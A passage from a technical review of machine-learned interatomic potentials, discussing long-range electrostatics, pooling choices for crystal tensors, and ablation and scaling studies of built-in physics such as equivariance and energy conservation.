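in units where the Coulomb constant is 1. A network predicts the charges $q_i$ from each atom's surroundings. In a repeating cell, the second sum converges too slowly to evaluate directly, so models use Ewald summation, which computes the slowly varying part as a sum over waves. In latent Ewald summation, the network learns the charges from energies and forces alone, without reference charges. For the two ions, charges of +1 and −1 restore the attraction at every distance as well as the correct energy of the isolated ions.

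Such charges still cannot respond to changes beyond the cutoff. One standard test is a pair of gold atoms on a magnesium oxide surface. Aluminium atoms several ångströms below the surface change the charge on the gold and determine whether the pair lies flat or stands upright. Ko, Finkler and colleagues (2021), in *A fourth-generation high-dimensional neural network potential with accurate electrostatics*, therefore combined atomic energies with charge equilibration, which finds the charges that minimise

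$$\sum_i\Big(\chi_iq_i+\tfrac12J_iq_i^2\Big)+\frac12\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{q_iq_j}{R_{ij}}$$

for a given total charge. The electronegativity $\chi_i$ describes how strongly an atom attracts electrons, and the hardness $J_i$ how strongly it resists becoming charged. The network predicts the electronegativities from local surroundings, but the minimisation involves every atom, so a distant aluminium atom can affect the gold.

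Adding a charge equilibration term to a sum of atomic energies destroys the sum's size consistency. When two neutral atoms are very far apart, the Coulomb term between them vanishes. If each has a hardness of 10 eV and their electronegativities differ by 3 eV, the energy is lowest at charges of ±3/20 = ±0.15, where it is 0.225 eV below that of the separate neutral atoms. In reality, each atom would keep a whole number of electrons.

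Baldwin, Batatia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Space of Self-Consistent Electrostatic Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, list this among the known failures of the classical method and warn that such problems can persist in learned versions. Another failure is that the polarisability of an insulator grows with the cube of its size, so doubling the length of an insulating chain multiplies its polarisability by about eight instead of roughly two. *Exact periodic electrostatics for latent-charge machine-learning potentials* (2026) attributes this excessive growth to charge that flows through the system in response to the electric potential. Charges predicted only from local surroundings cannot flow like this, so models with latent Ewald summation avoid the problem, but they also miss real long-range charge transfer.

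Many simulations do not need these additions. *Self-consistent Coulomb interactions for machine learning interatomic potentials* (2024) suggests that local models work as long as rearranging atoms does not alter the electric potential far away. The effects of distant molecules largely average out in a uniform liquid but not at a surface, and local models that describe a polar liquid well have systematic errors where it meets its vapour. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) cites similar failures for clusters and vapours.

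But Creed and colleagues also report that short-range networks such as MACE can pass the gold test and a similar one on sodium chloride clusters if their effective range is long enough, so those benchmarks do not require charge equilibration. This is weaker evidence that local networks can handle charge transfer in larger systems. Grasselli and colleagues suggest that local charge models succeed on such datasets because the structures vary so little that an atom's local surroundings can be correlated with what is happening farther away. That correlation might not hold in a larger structure.

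### A bulk tensor in a larger cell

A plain sum over atoms is the wrong prior for bulk properties of crystals. One such property is the piezoelectric tensor, which describes how a crystal's electric polarisation changes under strain. Describing the same crystal by a cell twice as large doubles a sum over atoms, but it must not change the tensor, which is a property of the material.

The main models in *The parity gap in crystal tensor prediction* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless sum over atoms. Polat and colleagues tested the effect of this on nine crystals, using supercells 2, 3 and 8 times as large as the original cell. The predicted tensor did not change with mean pooling, but with summation it grew in proportion to the number of atoms, so a prediction of 0.5 C/m² would become 4 C/m² in the largest supercell. Predictions that a network's built-in symmetry forces to be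 zero stayed zero with either readout.

Ordinary test data would hardly reveal this fault if each crystal appears in only one cell. The paper's main test checked whether networks predict a zero tensor where crystal symmetry requires one, and the choice of readout barely affected how often they failed. Networks without full mirror symmetry failed on about 90% of the crystals with either readout, but their false predictions were larger with the sum, with medians 1.6 to 2.4 times those with the mean. The supercell test needs only two predictions per crystal and no reference data.

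The mean passes the supercell test, but dividing by volume follows the physics more closely. Polarisation is dipole moment per unit volume, so a model could add up atomic contributions and divide by the volume of the cell. This also gives the same result for every supercell, but it differs from the mean when two materials pack different numbers of atoms into the same volume.

### Sums, locality and training data

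Almost two decades of use support the atomic energy sum as a practical choice. Baldwin and colleagues note that many widely used architectures, including most foundation models for materials, are still short-ranged. Potentials trained on small cells can reproduce DFT results in cells several times larger, which would not be possible if energies in ordinary solids and liquids were far from additive.

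These results do not isolate the benefit of the sum. Behler and Parrinello's potential combined the sum with a cutoff and shared weights, and each calculation on 64 atoms supplied 64 examples of atomic surroundings. The Coulomb-matrix model had none of these features, so its failures on larger systems could come from any of the differences. The PdCuH₂ comparison kept the sum and changed the training cells, and the error fell by a factor of more than 60, so a sum is evidently not enough without suitable data.

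Successful potentials also depend heavily on repeated correction. Behler and Parrinello ran simulations with early versions of their network, recalculated several hundred of the resulting structures with DFT, and added them to the training set if the errors were too large. Later developers often do something similar. A potential that performs well after several such rounds may have needed little extrapolation.

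An experiment could compare a sum of atomic energies with a sum of atomic vectors followed by an MLP, keeping the local network, the cutoff and the training cells fixed. The failures of EGNN and X-MACE on larger molecules suggest that summing atomic energies would work better, but those networks also differed from their competitors in other ways. Comparing a sum of atomic energies with a mean would be less informative, because the mean multiplied by the number of atoms is the same function as the sum, so the two can differ only in how training weights the errors.

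## Ablation and scaling studies of other built-in physics

Models that sum atomic energies usually have other physical priors built in, so we cannot tell from their success how much each prior contributes. In an ablation study, researchers remove or isolate one prior at a time. In a scaling study, they train models with and without a prior, using increasing amounts of data and compute, to see whether its benefit lasts. Both kinds of study have been done for several priors besides the sum, most often rotational equivariance, energy conservation and locality.

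### Rotational equivariance, energy conservation and locality

A function $f$ is equivariant under rotation if rotating the input rotates the output in the same way: $f(Rx)=R\,f(x)$ for every rotation $R$. Suppose two atoms lie on the x-axis and the force on one of them is (2, 0, 0) eV/Å. After the molecule turns by 90°, the correct force is (0, 2, 0) and the energy is unchanged. An equivariant network gets the second force right whenever it gets the first right. An ordinary network that reads raw coordinates might predict (0.1, 1.8, 0) and has to learn the rule from examples. The usual method is data augmentation, which randomly rotates each training molecule together with its forces.

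Forces conserve energy if they are the negative gradient of an energy function, $F=-\nabla E$. Moving the atoms around any closed loop then takes no net work. A network that predicts $E$ and differentiates it has this property for any weights, but a network that outputs forces directly need not have it. Suppose the true force on an atom in a plane is $(-x,-y)$, as from a spring, and a direct network predicts $(-x-0.004y,\;-y+0.004x)$. The error is only 0.4% of the force, but it always pushes the atom anticlockwise. An atom circling anticlockwise gains about 2.5% in energy per turn, so its energy doubles after about 28 turns.

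Locality means using a cutoff distance, as in Behler and Parrinello's potential. A standard transformer has no cutoff, so every atom can influence every other.

### Which part of a Hamiltonian network helps

A Hamiltonian neural network (HNN) learns a system's total energy $H(q,p)$ as a function of positions $q$ and momenta $p$, and derives the motion from it:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

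HNNs predict simple mechanical systems much better than neural ODEs, which output the rates of change directly. The common explanation was that HNNs conserve energy. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tested this by separating three properties:

- Energy conservation means that the learned energy stays constant along the predicted motion.
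- Symplectic structure means that the rates of change derive from some function $H$, which implies that the motion preserves volumes in the space of positions and momenta.
- Second-order structure means that positions change only through velocities, and forces change only the velocities.

They simulated pendulums made of rigid links or springs and measured the error on trajectories 20 times as long as those in training.

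Energy conservation did not explain the advantage. At the same trajectory error, HNNs and neural ODEs violated the true energy by similar amounts. An HNN conserves the energy it has learned, but training only fits the slopes of that function. A slope error of 0.01 over a distance of 100 adds up to an energy error of 1. Gruver and colleagues proved that the energy error after time $T$ is at most

$$T\,\delta\,\max\lVert\nabla H\rVert$$

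for either kind of network, where $\delta$ is the largest error in the predicted rates of change. In the experiments, the energy errors of both grew linearly with time.

To test whether symplectic structure helps, they trained neural ODEs with a penalty for violating it. Even the best penalty weight gave a negligible improvement, and in some systems the networks with smaller violations had larger trajectory errors.

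Second-order structure accounted for most of the gain. For a falling ball with a velocity of −5 m/s, a plain neural ODE has to learn that the height changes by −5 metres per second. A neural ODE with second-order structure has this relation built in and only has to learn the acceleration. With this one change, neural ODEs performed nearly as well as HNNs.

The remaining gap appeared in systems described by angles, such as pendulums with rigid links. In these coordinates, the energy is a much simpler function than its derivatives, so it is easier to learn. For spring pendulums in ordinary coordinates, the gap disappeared and the neural ODE was sometimes slightly better. As in the gravity test by Xu and colleagues, priors helped when they left the network a simpler function to learn.

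A stronger prior hurt performance where its assumptions did not hold. Gruver and colleagues also trained networks on simulated robots, whose motors and contacts with the ground change their energy. They trained on 40,000 three-step trajectories and tested on 200-step ones. HNNs did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot, while neural ODEs with second-order structure did best. Even this weaker prior did not always help, since plain neural ODEs were the most accurate on two other systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor.

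These tests go well outside the training range in time but not in system size, because none of them added links to a pendulum or joints to a robot. They therefore support testing each assumption separately more than they support any conclusion about aggregation.

Later work on HNNs is consistent with the finding. *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023) builds in the assumption that the energy is the sum of a kinetic part and a potential part. Gruver and colleagues had traced second-order structure to this kind of split. The 2023 paper reports that encouraging the split during training is redundant when the architecture already guarantees it.

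### Scaling curves for rotational equivariance

Scaling studies usually find that the test loss $L$ falls as a power of the training compute $C$:

$$L=F\,C^{-\gamma}.$$

A prior that only lowers $F$ reduces the loss by the same factor at every scale, while the advantage of one that raises the exponent $\gamma$ grows with scale.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one on simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The models saw the objects at two moments and predicted their positions at the next. The dataset had 400,000 trajectories, and training budgets ranged from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs). The fitted curves were

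$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=1.03\,C^{-0.268},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=0.14\,C^{-0.236}.$$

The equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's at every compute budget. The ordinary transformer would need roughly 13 times the compute to match that loss. The confidence intervals of the scaling exponents overlap, so it is unclear whether the gap would eventually close. If extrapolated, the two curves meet near $10^{27}$ FLOPs, but that is eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

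The equivariant model's advantage was much larger with few distinct training examples, but data augmentation closed this gap when the models trained on the same examples thousands of times. The advantage in compute may also be smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but models with equal counts differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, partly because the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently.

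Both transformers have some built-in physics. They ignore the order of their inputs, and they average the predicted motion over all of an object's surface elements, which keeps the object rigid. This mean aggregation substantially improved the results in preliminary tests.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) that exponents do depend on the architecture. They trained four message-passing networks to predict energies and forces, using one pass over 34 million molecules from the Open Molecules 2025 collection (OMol25). The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

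| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent $\gamma$ | Compute needed to halve the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain message passing | None built in | 0.142 | 130-fold |
| EGNN, extended version | Equivariant, with vectors | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | Equivariant, with higher-order features | 0.403 | 6-fold |

The exponents also rose with built-in symmetry when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours of processor time. Teaching the symmetry to the plain network did not work as well as building it in. A penalty for violating the symmetry left the exponent for compute unchanged. Data augmentation prevented overfitting when they reused 1% of the data 100 times, but the exponent was still about 0.14.

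The networks differ in more than symmetry, so the exponents do not isolate the effect of symmetry. GemNet-OC uses information from up to four atoms in each message, which may be why it scaled better than EGNN. Raising the order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent, although eSEN is equivariant at either order. A more detailed description of directions may therefore explain much of the improvement. Brehmer and colleagues tested symmetry more directly by comparing two closely matched transformers, but they did so on only one task.

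Two other studies add to the doubt about a universal exponent. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models*, Trikha, Chu and colleagues (2025) report that loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.242 for an equivariant network and 0.052 for a transformer, though they consider their transformer results insufficient to demonstrate scaling. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained three interatomic potentials on 10,000 to 1.16 million structures. Their exponents depended on the architecture, the predicted quantity, how they selected training structures, and the test set.

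The curves of Brehmer and colleagues and of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measure error within the training range. The test scenes had the same numbers of objects as the training scenes, and the 27,000 test molecules came from the same collection as the training molecules. A better exponent on such data means more accurate interpolation, but it does not show how error changes with system size.

### Transformers with less built-in physics

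Two other studies tested how well transformers perform with less built-in geometry. Both trained models on the same 4 million structures from OMol25 and tested them on molecules whose compositions do not occur in the training data. This benchmark tests extrapolation to new compositions but does not separately test larger molecules. As in the materials tests by Li and colleagues, the test examples can still closely resemble the training data.

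In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a standard transformer with a billion parameters the types and coordinates of the atoms, without a cutoff or a graph. They compared it with a 6-million-parameter version of eSEN trained with similar compute, about $10^{20}$ FLOPs. Despite its size, the transformer processed 100 atoms in 17 ms, compared with 26 ms for eSEN, because current hardware is better suited to the transformer's operations.

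*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer, TransIP, to learn how its internal vectors should change when a molecule rotates. A second network predicts the rotated molecule's vector from the original vector and the rotation, and training penalises the difference between this prediction and the vector TransIP produces for the rotated molecule. The largest version has 302 million parameters and trained for 80 passes over the data. Elhag and colleagues used 32 processors for these runs but did not match the compute of the baselines.

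| Model | Energy error (meV) | Energy error per atom (meV) | Force error (meV/Å) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eSEN, small, direct forces | 129.8 | 2.19 | 13.0 |
| eSEN, small, forces from energy | – | 1.89 | 11.1 |
| eSEN, medium, direct forces | – | 1.32 | 6.8 |
| GemNet-OC | – | 1.13 | 9.0 |
| Transformer, 1 billion parameters | 118.0 | – | 18.4 |
| TransIP, large | – | 1.60 | 14.7 |

The billion-parameter transformer had a 9% lower energy error than the small eSEN with direct forces but a 41% higher force error. TransIP was also more accurate than both small versions of eSEN on energies but not on forces, and the medium eSEN and GemNet-OC were more accurate than TransIP on energies and forces. The transformers are competitive with small equivariant networks, but these results do not show that built-in symmetry is unnecessary.

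Each transformer still relies on some prior knowledge. Kreiman and colleagues rotated their training molecules at random, and their model combines one energy per atom into the total. In its long training runs, TransIP also received the distances between atoms as input, partly with a cutoff. Distances do not change under rotation, so they supply some of the symmetry directly. In a shorter test with the small version of TransIP, adding them cut the force error from 82 to 41 meV/Å.

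With 1 million training molecules, Elhag and colleagues report a force error of 255 meV/Å for their method and 600 meV/Å for data augmentation. But their augmented transformers trained for at most five passes over the data, and their errors rose with model size, from 180 meV/Å for the smallest to 485 meV/Å for the largest. Kreiman and colleagues reached 18.4 meV/Å with augmentation and much longer training, so short training probably explains much of the difference.

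Kreiman and colleagues also examined what their transformer had learned. When they rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly (cosine similarity above 0.99). The attention weight between two atoms fell with their distance $r$, roughly as $1/r^2$ in the early layers and $1/r$ in the later ones. Within the range of the data, the network had learned both approximate equivariance and a form of locality.

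Beyond about 20 Å, however, attention stopped falling, probably because the training data contain few pairs of atoms that far apart. This could matter in larger systems, because an atom's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose each of an atom's 10 nearest neighbours has 20 times the weight of any more distant atom. If there are 50 other atoms, including those neighbours, the 10 receive 83% of the attention. If there are 5,000, they receive only 4%. The example is simplified, but the network can avoid such dilution only if it has learned to ignore distant atoms almost completely. Kreiman and colleagues note that large systems can be cut into smaller pieces to limit the computation. This would also limit the dilution, but it would reintroduce locality by hand.

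Another possible weakness of TransIP is that it aggregates the atoms' vectors into one vector before predicting the energy. EGNN and X-MACE do the same by summing the vectors, and their errors rose steeply on larger molecules. Testing TransIP on larger molecules would show whether attention and a large dataset avoid the problem.

### Forces that do not come from an energy

Computing forces by differentiating an energy typically takes two to three times as much computation as predicting them directly. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) tested how direct prediction affects simulations, using two versions of one network, PET, trained on liquid water. On test structures of the same kind, the force error was 19.4 meV/Å when differentiating an energy and 24.8 meV/Å when predicting forces directly. A developer might accept the larger error in exchange for the speed.

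Bigi and colleagues measured how far the forces are from conserving energy with the matrix $J$ of their derivatives with respect to the atomic positions. If the forces come from an energy, this matrix is symmetric. They therefore calculate

$$\lambda=\frac{\lVert J-J^{\top}\rVert}{2\lVert J\rVert},$$

which is 0 for forces that conserve energy and 1 for forces with no such part. The direct version of PET had $\lambda=0.004$, the same as in the example of the circling atom. ORB, a widely used general-purpose model that also predicts forces directly, had 0.015.

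In a simulation of an isolated system, the total energy should stay constant and the temperature should fluctuate around a steady value. When PET predicted forces directly, the water heated up by about 7 K per picosecond, and with ORB it heated up about ten times faster. At these rates, a nanosecond simulation, a modest length for many purposes, would gain thousands of degrees. The version that derived forces from an energy did not drift.

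Simulations often include a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature. Neither of two common kinds solved the problem:

- A thermostat that acts on each atom separately brought the average temperature to within 0.1 K of the target. But at that strength it slowed diffusion about fivefold, so the simulation needs far more steps and no longer gives realistic rates of motion.
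- A thermostat that acts on the total kinetic energy also kept the average correct, but the oxygen atoms were 10 K too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 K too cold. With ORB, oxygen was 70 K too cold and hydrogen 36 K too hot.

Augmentation can teach a network rotational symmetry but not energy conservation, which is a condition on the derivatives of the forces that no transformation of the input expresses. Training could in principle penalize $\lambda$, but computing the full matrix of derivatives takes up to $3N$ evaluations for $N$ atoms. Bigi and colleagues instead recommend combining direct forces with forces derived from an energy. Using the energy-derived forces to correct the direct ones at every eighth step gives results practically indistinguishable from a fully energy-conserving simulation, and takes only about 20% longer than using direct forces alone.

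Gruver and colleagues found no benefit from energy conservation, but they measured something different. They asked how closely the predicted motion follows the true motion for a limited time, which depends mainly on accurate accelerations. A molecular simulation needs to keep the right temperature over millions of steps, but it does not need to follow the exact path of every atom. Even a slightly wrong learned energy prevents a steady drift, because the sum of kinetic and learned potential energy stays constant.

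The water simulations go beyond the test data in duration, which lets small errors accumulate over many steps, but they do not specifically test larger systems. Bigi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Eissler and colleagues that violations of energy conservation become more pronounced in larger systems. Bigi and colleagues also found that the violation is relatively larger between distant atoms, with $\lambda$ for individual pairs approaching 1 at long range.

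More recent work reaches a similar conclusion at a larger scale. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that models without built-in rotational symmetry can match equivariant ones after training on large datasets. But models that predicted forces directly often did worse in applications than energy-conserving ones, even when their test errors were equal or lower. Kreiman and colleagues saw the same problem in their transformer. Its simulations had a significant energy drift when it predicted forces directly. The drift disappeared after further training with forces derived from the energy.

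### The argument from scale

Many machine learning researchers expect general methods to overtake built-in knowledge as data and compute grow. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the usual reference for this view. Applied to atoms, the argument runs:

1. The error of a general network falls predictably with more data, parameters and compute.
2. Given enough data, the network learns the physics that other models have built in.
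3. General networks make better use of current hardware, so the same budget buys them more training.
4. With enough scale, a general network will therefore match or beat one with built-in physics.

There is good evidence that general networks improve predictably with scale. Kreiman and colleagues fitted a curve to transformers with 5 to 90 million parameters, and it accurately predicted the error of one with 306 million. But predictable improvement does not guarantee that general networks will catch up. If the scaling exponents that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report hold at larger scales, the gap between a plain network and eSEN widens as compute increases. If the exponents are the same, as the results of Brehmer and colleagues allow, the general network stays behind by a constant factor, which faster hardware might offset.

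Whether data can replace a prior depends on the prior. Rotational symmetry is the easiest to replace, because augmentation can supply a correct example for any orientation of any training molecule. Mistakes about rotation also raise the error on ordinary test data, so training to reduce error favours learning the rule.

Energy conservation is harder to learn because small violations hardly affect the test error. Bigi and colleagues expect the problem to become less severe as models get more accurate, but the heating rate of their direct model would have to fall about 7,000-fold to keep the drift below 1 K over a nanosecond. Even with a compute-scaling exponent of 0.403, reducing a loss 7,000-fold would take billions of times more compute. Heating need not fall in proportion to the loss, but the calculation suggests that computing forces by differentiating an energy will remain the easier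 solution.

The conclusion that general networks will win also assumes that the systems of interest resemble the training data. For larger systems, the reply is that no quantity of small systems determines how a model behaves on large ones. Suppose a network $f$ predicts energies well for systems of up to $N$ atoms, the largest size in training. For a system $x$ of $n$ atoms, define

$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)+c\,\max(0,\,n-N).$$

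The two functions have identical errors on every training and test system of up to $N$ atoms, so their scaling curves are identical too. But with $N=100$ and $c=1$ eV, their predictions for a system of 500 atoms differ by 400 eV. Adding more systems of up to $N$ atoms cannot show which function is right.

The reply is logically sound but, like the theorem in Jegelka's survey, it shows only that a bad solution exists, not that training would find it. It also applies to models with built-in physics, because the data do not rule out that energies stop being additive above 100 atoms. A model that sums local energies assumes that energies remain additive, which is well founded for many materials. Where it holds, the remaining question is whether the small systems contain the atomic surroundings that occur in the large ones, which researchers can check.

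Supporters of general methods can also add larger systems to the training data, as far as the compute needed for DFT allows. They could also place two training molecules far apart and label the pair with the sum of their energies, which requires no new DFT calculation. This would augment the data for size, but only up to the largest system generated, whereas random rotations cover every orientation. The pairs would also contain no information about how atoms interact across a larger molecule. None of the transformer studies above reports trying this augmentation.

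A direct test would be to train a transformer and a local, energy-summing network on small molecules at several compute budgets, then plot their errors on much larger ones. If the transformer's error fell as steadily with compute on large molecules as on small ones, the reply would matter much less in practice. The closest evidence so far comes from Keane and colleagues, who found that a model's relative loss is strongly associated with how much the test set's chemistry differs from the training set's.
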